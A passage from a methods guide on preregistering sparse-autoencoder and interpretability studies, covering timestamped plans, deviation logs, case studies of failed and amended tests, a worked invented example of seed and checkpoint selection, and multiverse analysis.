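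A hash that points to a private repository has the same weakness. *What Does a Harness Repair?* reports four preregistered studies, and the freeze times of the first three are recorded only in the team's own repository. The team says readers can use the hashes to check which file it froze, but not when. *LuthorSQL* likewise describes its commit times as the team's own records. Two of its registrations first entered the repository together with their results, so even the private record can't show which came first. The team plans to use an external registry in future.

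For a trusted timestamp, the team sends a hash of the plan to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time, signs both and returns the result as a file called a token. Anyone with the original file, the token and the authority's public certificate can verify the time. The authority never sees the plan, so the team can keep it private. But the team could timestamp three plans, predicting an increase, a decrease and no change, and later publish only the one whose prediction came true. A public registry makes the other plans much harder to hide.

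Repeated registration can also help date amendments. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of methods for finding unusual graphs, registered hashes of its files with the Open Science Framework (OSF) at four milestones. The first two were about five hours apart. If an amendment is in the second set of files but not the first, the team must have added it to those files between the two registrations. The team's private records give more precise times, but readers have to trust them. The registrations were under embargo until the first version of the paper appeared and are now public.

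None of these records shows that the main run came after the freeze. One way to show this is to use data that didn't exist when the plan was frozen. *What Does a Harness Repair?* cites a study by Thomas and colleagues that tested the first eligible model released after its plan, and calls this a stronger standard than its own. A team testing existing SAEs could instead use documents published after the freeze.

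A team training new SAEs could show that it trained them after the freeze by stating in the plan that the main run's seeds will be computed from the timestamp token. Nobody can predict the timestamping authority's signature on the token, so an SAE trained from one of those seeds can't be older than the freeze. The team should deposit the token within minutes, before it has time to train SAEs from several tokens and choose the best.

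### Sakib's study: a freeze after one run had finished

In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a small language model to use office software despite random faults. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and Sakib compared giving all eight the same faults with giving each attempt its own. Sakib froze the plan on 8 September 2026 and had two independent authorities timestamp its hash, so the date doesn't depend on one organisation's clock, keys or survival.

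Thirteen of the 14 runs started after the freeze. The other was a finished pilot, which Sakib disclosed in the plan and kept in the main analysis. Sakib says the decision rules were in place before the pilot finished, but the timestamps can't confirm this because they date from after it finished.

Including the pilot affected one of the results. The table shows the advantage of shared faults when tools fail at random. The primary measure is the average success rate during training, from 0 to 1. The recovery test measures success, in percentage points, when the first attempt at every change to the records fails. Under both rules, shared faults also had to do better in every seed.

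| Seed | Primary measure | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (includes the pilot) | +0.054 | +7.3 |
| 1 | −0.002 | +1.6 |
| 2 | +0.059 | +7.3 |
| Average of all three | +0.037 | +5.4 |
| Average without seed 0 | +0.029 | +4.5 |
| Average required | +0.030 | +5.0 |

The primary test failed with or without the pilot because seed 1 was slightly negative. The recovery test passed only because of the seed that included the pilot. Even with the pilot, its 95% interval ran from −1.0 to 12.2, so the pass is weak evidence of a benefit. Repeating that run with a new seed after the freeze would have given a cleaner test.

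### Amendments and deviations

An amendment is a change that the team records before seeing any data that could influence it, so the amended plan can still support a confirmatory test. Richards's hook-site correction was an amendment because it came before any main-sample data. A deviation is a departure from the plan that the team makes after seeing relevant data or doesn't record in time. A deviation can improve a study, but readers have to consider whether the results influenced it.

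To judge a change to the plan, readers need to know what the team knew when they made it, and "before the data" or "after the data" may not be precise enough. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studied software package names that language models invent, and checked whether they existed in public registries. Its log has 20 dated changes. The team made 13 before the first live check, six after it but before seeing any comparison between groups, and one after the analysis. The middle six included rules for unpublished and removed packages. It is hard, though not impossible, to choose a rule that favours one group after seeing individual packages but no group results. Grouping the changes by what the team knew lets readers judge those six for themselves.

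Sakib's amendment is another mixed case. The plan was to measure the pilot run at five points, but the weights saved at three of them no longer existed. Before the remaining runs, Sakib added a second run to the measurements and changed some calculations. Sakib knew the pilot's results when making these changes, but not the new measurements. The amendment affects only the hypothesis about those measurements.

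Sakib also departed from the planned hardware for some runs, which could have mattered. In the part of the study where the grader randomly marked correct work as wrong, a repeat of one run on different hardware scored 0.902 instead of 0.852. Using the repeat in the analysis would raise the average advantage of shared faults from 0.003 to about 0.019. The test would still fail, since it required 0.030 and a positive result from every seed. Reporting a calculation like this is more useful to readers than saying that a deviation was minor. Sakib admits that some of the later changes weren't logged when they were made, so the deviation log isn't a complete record.

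Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, kept every version of the plan as it changed. The study examines interference between two sets of training changes when both are added to one language model. Zhu froze version 1.0 on 2 August 2026 and marked each later version as coming before or after particular results. Version 1.5, which came after the first experiment, set predictions for the next one and did not change the first experiment's verdict.

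This let Zhu learn from a failed prediction without hiding it. Zhu had predicted with 60% confidence that a measure of interference inside the model would be larger for plain prompts than for prompts in an instruction template. The opposite happened with all three seeds. Zhu recorded the failure, then predicted that removing the interference would still affect the output more for plain prompts, which it did.

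Of the study's 14 original predictions, seven held, four failed and three were "split": the general pattern was right but a number was wrong. For example, one split prediction was that a share would be 4–8%, but it was 12.6%. On a strict reading, the split predictions also failed. The seven successes include a check that the numerical software worked and at least three predictions written after the first experiment. The total is therefore not a success rate for 14 forecasts made at the same time, but readers can use the versions and stated confidences to assess each prediction separately.

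A reliable date doesn't guarantee that a team followed its plan. Of the four studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, only the fourth was registered externally, with OSF. Its plan required the team to record hashes of the exact prompts before the first call in the replication stage. The team didn't do this, and classified the omission as a deviation only after seeing the results. The paper therefore calls all of that study's results descriptive.

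### How often researchers disclose deviations

The best evidence here comes from psychology. Claesen and colleagues examined every article in *Psychological Science* that earned the journal's preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. After excluding studies with unclear or very incomplete plans, they had 27 left. Two had no deviations and one disclosed all of them. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose, and nine of those 24 disclosed none.

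| Part of the plan | Studies that disclosed all deviations | Studies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 5 | 13 |

Fourteen studies reported analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of them disclosed this fully. Five left out planned analyses. Some of the other deviations mattered much less. For example, one study disclosed that it had tested 81 children instead of 80. In PLOS's *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, Hilda Bastian notes that some of the deviations counted were very minor or open to dispute. Claesen and colleagues may also have missed some deviations, because they counted unclear cases as no deviation.

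These were early preregistrations in one journal, which didn't review the plans, so the 89% figure can't be applied to SAE research. But it does show that readers need to compare a paper with its plan even when the paper has a badge or a registry link. Claesen and colleagues often found this difficult because the two documents used different terms or levels of detail. Using the same names for metrics and exclusion rules in both would help.

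### What to put in a deviation log

A team should write each entry when it makes the change, not when it writes the paper. The invented example below concerns a comparison of two SAE recipes with a materiality threshold of 0.02.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and time | D3, 14 March, 10:20 UTC |
| Frozen rule | Clause 4.2: score every SAE on 200 test passages |
| Change | Drop 12 passages that also appear in the selection set |
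| Reason | The duplicate filter skipped one file |
| What the team knew | Scores for 4 of 20 SAEs, seen by one person |
| Claims affected | The primary comparison |
| Result under each rule | 0.031 (0.024 to 0.038) with 200 passages; 0.029 (0.022 to 0.036) with 188 |
| Consequence | The verdict is "supported" either way; report both |
| Evidence | The commit that changed the list, and its hash |

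The team fills in the results later, but the rest of the entry should stay as first written. The log should include amendments too, so readers can find every change in one place.

Sometimes a team can't recover the result that the frozen rule would have produced. *What Does a Harness Repair?* reports that three changes in its third study affected when an automated search would stop or restart, and that nobody knows what the search would have selected under the original code. In such cases, the team should record in the log that the original result is unknown and limit its claim to the procedure it used.

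### HiPACE: a failed measure and a second test

The HiPACE study by Zhang and colleagues shows how a team can continue after its preregistered test fails. Their theory predicts when one shared latent will replace the separate latents for a family of related concepts, which is called absorption. Suppose k members of a family are active, and each is the sum of a shared direction and an individual part of length α. The SAE's loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each active latent.

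Separate latents reconstruct the activation perfectly and cost λk. A single shared latent costs λ, but misses every member's own part, adding an error of α²k. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

A family with a low threshold should be more likely to have a shared latent, so the theory predicts a negative correlation between the threshold and the amount of sharing.

In simulated data, the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. This agreement mostly checks the algebra, since the simulation compares the same two losses as the prediction. SAEs trained on simulated data were a better test and came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

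For real SAEs, Zhang and colleagues took families of 4 to 10 words from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They measured sharing as the proportion of a family's words that had the same most active latent. They couldn't observe k directly, so they used the family's total size, K. The prediction would pass if the correlation was −0.6 or lower, and would count as falsified if it was above −0.3.

They amended the plan four times and say they dated each amendment before the measurements it affected. The first switched the model from Gemma-2-2B, which required accepting a licence manually, to Pythia-160m. The third introduced the measure of sharing described above. The fourth added a replication on Pythia-410m and committed the team to publishing it whatever the result.

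The correlation across 50 families was +0.41 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.62), opposite to the predicted direction. In the replication, it was +0.12 on Pythia-160m at a different hook site and +0.49 on Pythia-410m.

Zhang and colleagues traced the positive result to family size. For a family of K words, the measure can't fall below 1/K, because even if every word has a different most active latent, each latent accounts for one word in K. This minimum is 0.25 for a family of four and 0.10 for a family of ten. The estimated threshold also falls with family size, because K/(K − 1) is 1.33 for four words and 1.11 for ten. Small families therefore tend to score higher on both quantities, whether or not the SAE shares latents.

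Dummy data could have revealed this before the freeze. If each word gets a random latent, there is no real sharing, but the measure still falls as families get larger and tends to correlate positively with the threshold. Correcting the measure didn't support the theory either. When the team subtracted 1/K from it, the correlation was close to zero, not negative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both the measure and the theory may have failed.

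The replacement measure, developed on 50 discovery families, compares how closely the SAE's decoder columns match a family's shared direction with how closely they match the directions of individual members. The analysis also adjusts for family size. The shared direction was an average at layer 6 and, at layer 11, a principal component, the direction along which the family's activations vary most.

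The team then froze the measures and filters and applied them to families whose parent concepts and words were not in the discovery set. The correlations were −0.605 across 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 across 41 families at layer 11. Both were stronger than the correlations from random regroupings of the words. The choice of direction mattered at layer 11, where the simple average used at layer 6 did not give a clearly stronger correlation than random regroupings (p = 0.108).

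This second test is good evidence that the new correlations did not come only from searching through measures on the first 50 families. With 75 families, the approximate 95% interval for the layer 6 correlation runs from −0.74 to −0.42, so the true value could be on either side of the original pass mark of −0.6.

The test used new words but the same trained SAEs, so it also can't show whether another seed or model would give the same result. Zhang and colleagues name the larger Pythia model as the next step. They also note that they didn't match the random groups to the real families on word frequency, similarity between words and other properties, which could explain some of the correlation.

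It also doesn't confirm the theory's explanation. The threshold still uses family size in place of the number of active members. Both the threshold and the new measure depend on directions computed from the model's activations, so the correlation might partly reflect the shape of those activations instead of whether the SAE uses shared or separate latents. Repeating the calculation with a random decoder would help test this.

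In later interventions, adding the family's shared direction to the activations made the model favour the parent concept, but adding a member's direction had the same median effect (0.0523). Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim to the family's directions as a group.

### Reporting a failed primary test

A paper should report the primary result first, with its original criterion, and then explain what the team did next. For HiPACE, a short table could present both.

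| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered measure, 50 families | Confirmatory, failed | +0.41; required −0.6 or lower |
| New measure, 50 discovery families | Exploratory | −0.681 and −0.933 |
| New measure, unseen families | Confirmatory for the new measure only | −0.605 and −0.914 |
| Interventions on activations | Exploratory | Same median effect for shared and member directions |

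Zhang and colleagues disclose the failed test in the main text and describe it fully in an appendix, but their abstract gives only the later correlations. Someone who reads only the abstract would think the theory had passed its first test on real SAEs. One more sentence would fix this: "Our preregistered measure failed, with a correlation of +0.41 against a required −0.6 or lower."

Sakib reports in the abstract that both primary tests failed, alongside the more favourable results. Under the plan, if both failed, the paper would focus on how shared faults affect the training calculations and when they help, instead of claiming faster learning. Deciding this before the main run makes it harder for a team to promote a secondary result when the primary one fails.

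## A worked plan and four readings of the same results

The following study is invented, including its two SAE recipes, its pilot and its results. A team has added a new loss term to an SAE recipe (A) and wants to know whether the new recipe (B) raises probing accuracy by at least 0.02. HASH-1 to HASH-4 stand in for hashes that a real plan would give in full.

### The plan

| Line | Item | Frozen entry |
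|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim | On Pythia-160m, recipe B gives a probing accuracy at least 0.02 higher than recipe A, on average over seeds |
| 2 | Materiality threshold | 0.02, set before the pilot. B takes 15% longer to train, and the team wouldn't switch for a smaller gain |
| 3 | Model | EleutherAI/pythia-160m, branch step143000, commit HASH-1; tokenizer from the same commit; 32-bit precision |
| 4 | Hook site | blocks.6.hook_resid_post, counting blocks from 0; 768 numbers per token; no changes to the weights on loading |
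| 5 | Training text | The Pile, commit HASH-2, without duplicates or any document in the probing data; sequences of 1,024 tokens |
| 6 | Special tokens | Leave start, end and padding tokens out of SAE training and all scores |
| 7 | Recipe A | BatchTopK, 16,384 latents, k = 80 |
| 8 | Recipe B | Recipe A, plus 0.01 times the average squared cosine similarity between the decoder columns of 1,024 latents, drawn at random at each step |
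| 9 | Training settings | Adam optimiser; 2,048 activations per step; learning rate 0.0003, rising from zero over the first 1,000 steps and falling to zero over the last 20% |
| 10 | Stopping step | Step 244,140 (499,998,720 activations). Only the SAE saved at this step counts towards the verdict |
| 11 | Seed grid | Seeds 101 to 108 for each recipe, 16 runs in total. Each seed sets the initial weights and the data order, which A and B share. Report all 16 scores |
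| 12 | Primary metric | SAEBench sparse probing with one latent, commit HASH-3: plain average of test accuracy over 35 yes-or-no tasks, each with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples of up to 128 tokens |
| 13 | Evaluation seeds | 201 to 208, one for each pair of SAEs; score each SAE once |
| 14 | Failed runs | A script checks the training logs before any scoring. A run fails if its loss becomes infinite or NaN, if it stops early, or if under 1% of latents fire on a fixed million tokens. Failed runs keep their score, or get 0.5 if they have none. After a power cut or disk fault, restart with the same seed |
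| 15 | Other exclusions | None |
| 16 | Analysis | Subtract A's score from B's for each seed; average the eight differences with equal weight; compute a 95% interval from the t-distribution with 7 degrees of freedom |
| 17 | Verdict | Supported if the interval is wholly above 0.02, not supported if wholly below, otherwise inconclusive. Undefined if A fails on every seed |
| 18 | Secondary results | Explained variance, accuracy with five latents, and the primary metric at steps 48,828, 97,656, 146,484 and 195,312. None can change the verdict |
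| 19 | Pilot | Four learning rates for each recipe, compared by reconstruction error; 0.0003 was best for both. Then seeds 1 to 5 for each recipe, to estimate the spread of the differences (standard deviation 0.008). The script hid their average. The test uses none of these runs |
| 20 | Prior knowledge | The team has seen SAEBench scores for public SAEs at layer 8 of this model, but none at block 6 |
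| 21 | Software, hardware and release | Lock file HASH-4; one type of graphics processor; release the code, all logs, all 16 SAEs and every score |
| 22 | Status and changes | No main run has started. Record every change in the deviation log |

Line 3 gives the repository because "Pythia-160M" is ambiguous in practice. For example, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) says that its three public SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M, but they come from a repository with "pythia-160m-deduped" in its name. The hook site in line 4 is the output of the seventh of the model's 12 blocks, the same site that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses for this model.

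In line 11, the seed changes both the initial weights and the data order because the claim is about what the recipe usually produces. To find out which matters, a team could vary them separately, as Li did in the study of attribution graphs.

The settings in line 12 come from Karvonen and colleagues, who average each latent's activation over the text before choosing a latent. The metric uses only these activations, not the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a Gemma SAE, accuracy with five latents only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, although the SAE could no longer reconstruct anything. Line 1 therefore makes no claim about reconstruction, and line 18 includes explained variance so that readers can see whether B has damaged reconstruction.

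The claim also covers only one model. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for metrics that use labelled concepts, including sparse probing. They think Pythia-160M represents many of those concepts only weakly.

To allow for error in the pilot's standard deviation of 0.008, the team planned for 0.0125, the upper limit of its one-sided 80% interval. At that standard deviation, a study with eight seeds has about an 80% chance of returning "supported" if the true gain is 0.034, or "not supported" if it is 0.006. Between these values, an inconclusive result becomes more likely. If the team expected a gain of 0.025, it would need about 51 seeds for an 80% chance of a "supported" verdict.

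After drafting the plan, the team checked it for gaps against two published templates. The form for engineering experiments by van Miltenburg and colleagues covers software, hardware and familiarity with the data, so the team added lines 20 and 21. Vaccaro's template has items for the history of pilot testing and a statement that data collection hasn't begun, which are in lines 19 and 22 of the plan. Neither template has a specific item for a hook site or a stopping step, so a team could complete both and still leave those choices open.

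### The planned analysis

All 16 runs passed the check in line 14. The differences in probing accuracy (B minus A) were:

| Seed | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 | 107 | 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.031 | −0.004 | 0.012 | 0.006 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

They add up to 0.064, so the average is 0.008. The squared distances from that average add up to 0.001154, which gives

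standard deviation = √(0.001154 / 7) = 0.0128

standard error = 0.0128 / √8 = 0.0045

95% interval = 0.008 ± 2.365 × 0.0045 = −0.003 to 0.019

The whole interval is below 0.02, so the verdict under line 17 is "not supported". Most of the interval is above zero, so B may still be slightly better than A, but the data are evidence against a gain large enough for the team to switch.

The verdict is close. The upper limit is 0.0187 to four decimal places. A 99% interval would run from −0.008 to 0.024, which would change the verdict to "inconclusive". Either confidence level would have been a reasonable choice before the study, so the plan has to specify one.

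### Reporting the best seed

A paper could report only seed 101 and say that B improves probing accuracy by 0.031. Line 11 forbids this by requiring all 16 scores, and line 16 requires the average over all eight seeds.

The largest of eight differences can easily be this large by chance. If the recipes were equally good and the differences had the same standard deviation, the largest of eight would average 0.018 and exceed 0.02 in about 39% of studies. Picking the largest difference also favours pairs in which A did badly, so the 0.031 might come from an unusually poor A rather than a good B.

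Without the plan, readers can't tell whether the team trained one pair or eight. They can compare the 0.031 difference with the metric's noise, but the answer depends on which noise estimate they use. Chanin's threshold for telling two single scores apart is 0.035 for the Gemma SAE with about 65,000 latents, so 0.031 would not be convincing. The standard deviation was 0.009 for that SAE but 0.006 for one on GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers and dimensions as Pythia-160m. With 0.006, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.024, which 0.031 exceeds.

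Readers would learn more from another pair trained from a new seed. None of the other seven differences reaches 0.02, so a new pair would probably show a much smaller gain.

### Dropping two seeds as "not converged"

Seeds 102 and 105 gave negative differences. If the team drops them, the other six average 0.013, with a standard deviation of 0.0104 and a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.024. The interval now excludes zero, and the team could report a statistically significant improvement (p ≈ 0.03).

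Line 14 forbids this, because the script found no failed runs and a failed run would have stayed in the analysis anyway. The excuse is also suspicious. If poor convergence made the difference negative, B's run was probably the one that converged poorly, since a poorly converged A run would usually raise the difference. Dropping the pair would then hide a weakness of the new recipe.

Dropping negative results can produce an apparent gain where none exists. If the recipes were equally good, about half of the differences would be negative. Removing them would leave an average of about 0.8 × 0.0128, or 0.010, which is larger than the average the team found.

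If the paper reports that two runs didn't converge, a reader can ask for their training logs and scores, check whether the other runs would pass the same convergence test, and repeat the analysis with the two runs included. If it reports only that the team used six seeds, the reader has no reason to suspect that any runs were dropped, because six is a normal number.

Gaps in the seed numbers may be a sign that runs were left out. For example, a list that reads 101, 103, 104, 106, 107 and 108 is missing 102 and 105. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses seeds 42, 137, 0, 1 and 2 by default, and reports how many it used when an experiment has fewer. Nothing suggests that any seed is missing from that list, but readers couldn't spot a missing seed in a list without a regular sequence. Using consecutive seeds takes no extra work and makes omissions easier to spot.

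### Choosing a saved step

The team also scored the SAEs saved earlier in training, as line 18 requires. Each figure below is an average over all eight seeds.

| Step | Activations | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 48,828 | 100 million | 0.003 |
| 97,656 | 200 million | 0.010 |
| 146,484 | 300 million | 0.016 |
| 195,312 | 400 million | 0.012 |
| 244,140 (final) | 500 million | 0.008 |

Reporting the SAEs from step 146,484 doubles the reported effect. If the differences varied as much there as at the final step, the 95% interval would be 0.005 to 0.027, which excludes zero. This version is harder to criticise than the other two because it uses every seed. Line 10 rules it out because only the step specified there counts towards the verdict.

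Some of the rise and fall in the table is probably noise. The five averages have a standard deviation of about 0.005, close to the standard error of the final average. But SAEs saved from the same run share much of their random variation, so noise alone should produce a smoother curve than it would across five independent measurements. Part of the pattern may therefore be real. For example, B could learn faster than A and then lose its lead.

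If the team thinks so, it can report the whole curve as exploratory and freeze a new plan with a budget of 300 million activations and new seeds. The new study would also need a shorter learning-rate schedule, because the current one starts lowering the rate only at step 195,312.

A paper that says "we trained each SAE on 300 million tokens" would look normal, since Chanin used the same budget for 12 SAEs. A reader might notice the selection if the released configuration still lists a run length of 244,140 steps, or if the logs show that the learning rate never falls. If the team publishes neither the configuration nor the logs, the reader has little evidence of the selection.

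The intervals from dropping the two seeds and from choosing an earlier step both include 0.02, so both results are still inconclusive under line 17. To present either as a success, the team has to ask whether B is better at all instead of whether it is at least 0.02 better. Readers without the plan wouldn't know that the team had ever set a threshold.

Releasing the code doesn't solve this. Anyone who reran it for seed 101 would get 0.031 again, apart from small numerical differences. As Vaccaro points out, open code lets others reproduce the analysis in the paper, but it doesn't reveal the alternatives the researchers tried first.

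### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer needs the frozen plan, the deviation log and the score of every run. Some studies release more. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* includes results for each cell and hashes of the datasets, so a reviewer can regenerate the data and check it against the hashes.

1. **Date.** Find the version that the team froze. Check its hash and outside timestamp, and compare the date with the earliest main-run log.
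2. **Claim.** Compare the plan's claim, primary metric and threshold with the abstract. Look for a lower threshold, a different metric or a test against zero.
3. **Inputs.** Compare the model repository, commit, hook site and text in the plan with those in the released configuration.
4. **Runs.** Multiply the recipes by the seeds and count the scores. The invented study should have 16.
5. **Exclusions.** For each missing run, latent, token or test item, find the rule that allows the exclusion and the record that triggered it. Recalculate the result with the item restored if its score is available.
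6. **Training.** Check that the scored SAEs come from the planned step and that the learning-rate schedule ends there.
7. **Arithmetic.** Recalculate the average, the interval and the verdict from the individual scores.
8. **Other analyses.** Look for planned analyses that the paper leaves out, and for unplanned ones that it doesn't label exploratory.
9. **Changes.** Match every difference between the paper and the plan to an entry in the deviation log. Check what the team knew when it made the change.
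10. **Gaps.** List the choices that the plan left open. Ask for the result under at least one other reasonable choice for each that could affect the verdict.

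## What preregistration leaves open, and what can be used beside it

In the invented study, using a 99% interval instead of a 95% one would have changed the verdict from "not supported" to "inconclusive". The plan stopped the team from choosing between the two afterwards, but the verdict still depended on which one the plan specified. A frozen plan commits a team to one set of choices and doesn't show what results other reasonable choices would have given. Two teams could therefore freeze different sensible plans, follow them exactly and reach opposite conclusions.

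### Thousands of defensible analyses of one behaviour

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often this happens in circuit discovery, another branch of interpretability. Circuit discovery treats a model as a network of components joined by edges and looks for a set of edges (the circuit) that produces a given behaviour. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has 156 components, the attention heads and MLPs in its blocks, joined by 32,491 edges in Mahale's set-up.

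Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published work:

- the objective used to find important edges (7 options)
- the method of disabling an edge (7 options) and, for five of these methods, the kind of altered prompt that supplies replacement values (4 options), making 22 combinations
- the metric for judging a circuit (4 options)
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size (3 options)
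- the wording of the prompts (2 options)
- the seed (5 options).

Multiplying these gives 18,480 specifications, which Mahale preregistered. One objective crashed inside the software library, leaving 15,840. For 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim.

Fixed code turned each circuit into a short statement, modelled on the documentation that the EU AI Act requires. The statement gives the part of the model where the behaviour mainly arises (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). If n_c of the N specifications give statement c, the chance that two specifications picked at random disagree is

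1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

This came to 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", contradicts it and came from 28.5%.

Mahale then recalculated the rate using only pairs that had one setting in common.

| Setting in common | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| None required | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
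| Method of disabling edges | 70.1% |
| Objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Kind of altered prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

Fixing the seed barely changed the disagreement between specifications, but "seed" here means only which prompts the analyst samples. Mahale studied one trained model, so the result doesn't apply to SAE training seeds. It also doesn't show that the choice of prompts is harmless, because two specifications with the same seed can still differ in the six other choices, and those differences alone produce nearly all the disagreement. Measuring the seed's effect would require varying it while holding the other six choices fixed.

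Much of the 73.2% disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, which is above the 20% limit set in advance. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so circuit discovery does find something beyond chance. The 27.1% includes the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all gave the same statement. Without them, the disagreement rate for pairs of equal size is about 45%.

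The circuits found under different specifications differed in both structure and behavior, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism. Half of all pairs shared 4% or less of their combined edges. Two circuits typically matched on whether a prompt came out right or wrong in 60% of cases, barely more than expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015).

The study is a single-author preprint on one model and one task. As of the 12 August 2026 version, Mahale had preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it. The exact percentages also depend on the grid. The threshold rule discarded 0.3% of the specifications for one metric and 63–78% for the others, so the first metric accounts for 52% of the claims. If we count "no circuit" as a tenth outcome, the rate across all 15,840 specifications is about 67%. The calculation also treats every specification as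 equally defensible, although some researchers might not accept a circuit containing nearly a third of the model's edges as an explanation. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but the settings clearly matter a great deal for this task.

### Running many specifications

Mahale's design is a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed for psychology in 2016. The researcher runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. This shows whether a conclusion depends on which choices were made, which a single fixed plan can't show. Someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable, and deciding after seeing the results would reintroduce selection, so the list of combinations needs to be preregistered too.

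In an SAE study, the compute needed depends on which choices the team varies. The invented study trained 16 SAEs. Covering every combination of two widths, two sparsity levels and two hook sites would take 128. But the team could vary the scoring without training more SAEs. It could use probes with one latent or five, average over 35 tasks or over 5 datasets, and take each latent's average or highest activation in a text. That gives eight specifications for the same 16 SAEs. The plan would still name one as primary, and would state how many of the eight must give the same verdict before the paper can call it robust.

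Mahale proposes a rule of this kind, under which a claim is fit for official documentation only if at least a set share of the specifications produce the most common statement. The lowest threshold considered was 80%, about twice the share the study found. The share isn't a significance test, because the specifications reuse the same model and data and so aren't independent.

AI agents could greatly reduce the work of multiverse analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had language-model agents analyse three datasets almost 5,000 times in total, with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate for each dataset. A third of the analyses failed an automated audit, and the rest still disagreed widely. Agents encouraged to search for a supportive analysis, p-hacking if necessary, supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents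 told that it was implausible. The audit only narrowed this gap. Agents therefore make it easier to report the full spread of results, but also to select a preferred one.

Agents can also test whether a written method is precise enough. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents one human team's documented method, and the results clustered around that team's estimate, so the details missing from the document had made little difference. An SAE team could do the same with a draft plan and pilot data. Widely varying results would show that some clauses need more detail. Similar results would be weaker evidence that the plan is precise, since the agents may fill the gaps in the same way.

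### Locked test sets, replication and resampling

A locked test set stops a team from tuning its method to the test data, as long as the team uses the set only once. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways this can fail. For instance, test examples can end up in the training data, or the team may adjust the model after a disappointing test score.

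Even a locked test set can't show whether the team chose an easy version of the question. In one set of social-media data, a model could predict with close to 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least 10 re-posts, but predictions of the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variation. Few posts reach 10 re-posts, so always answering "no" would be right most of the time. A team could try both versions on validation data and publish only the yes-or-no version without misusing the test set.

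Hofman and colleagues therefore propose a two-part plan. Before training, the team records the question, data, metrics and baselines. After validation but before the test, it records the final model and any changes to the first part. This would suit an SAE study that needs a pilot, since the team could freeze the question before the pilot and the settings after it. The main drawback is that testing uses up the test data, as happened when Sion tested a probe that had little chance of passing.

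Independent replication can catch mistakes and undisclosed choices that affect all of the first team's work. It works best when the second team writes its own code and trains its own SAEs, which can take as many resources as the original study. Both teams can still be wrong if they use the same poor metric.

Resampling tests whether a result depends on the particular prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, and ran circuit discovery on each. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. As a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, Méloux and colleagues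 suggest an average of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, or about 89% of edges shared.

New datasets of the same kind gave a higher average, 0.79. This is surprising because resampling is meant to imitate collecting new data. One possible reason is that each resampled set repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals. A team that can easily generate new prompts should probably do that instead of resampling.

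Resampling under one set of choices also can't show what would happen under another. When Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined scores across prompts and how they disabled edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit went from 28 edges to 10, and the two versions shared only three. Stability doesn't guarantee correctness either, since a method that always returned the whole model would get the maximum stability score of 1.

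| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Choosing the analysis after seeing the results | Whether another reasonable plan would agree | Planning time and less freedom later |
| Multiverse analysis | Dependence on one set of choices | Flaws common to every specification | Low for scoring choices, high for training choices |
| Locked test set | Tuning to the test data | Whether the test asks the right question | Data that can be used only once |
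| Independent replication | One team's mistakes, luck and undisclosed choices | Flaws common to both teams' methods | Up to a whole new study |
| Resampling | Dependence on particular prompts or documents | Other settings, and results that are stable but wrong | Many reruns, plus new SAEs if the training data vary |

For an SAE study with limited resources, the useful combination that needs the fewest of them is a frozen plan, a locked test set and a short preregistered list of alternative ways to score the same SAEs. Resampling the test documents takes little extra compute, but it doesn't replace training SAEs with several seeds.

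### Objections and replies

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) responds to van Miltenburg and colleagues' proposal with a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. Many of the sceptic's arguments apply directly to interpretability.

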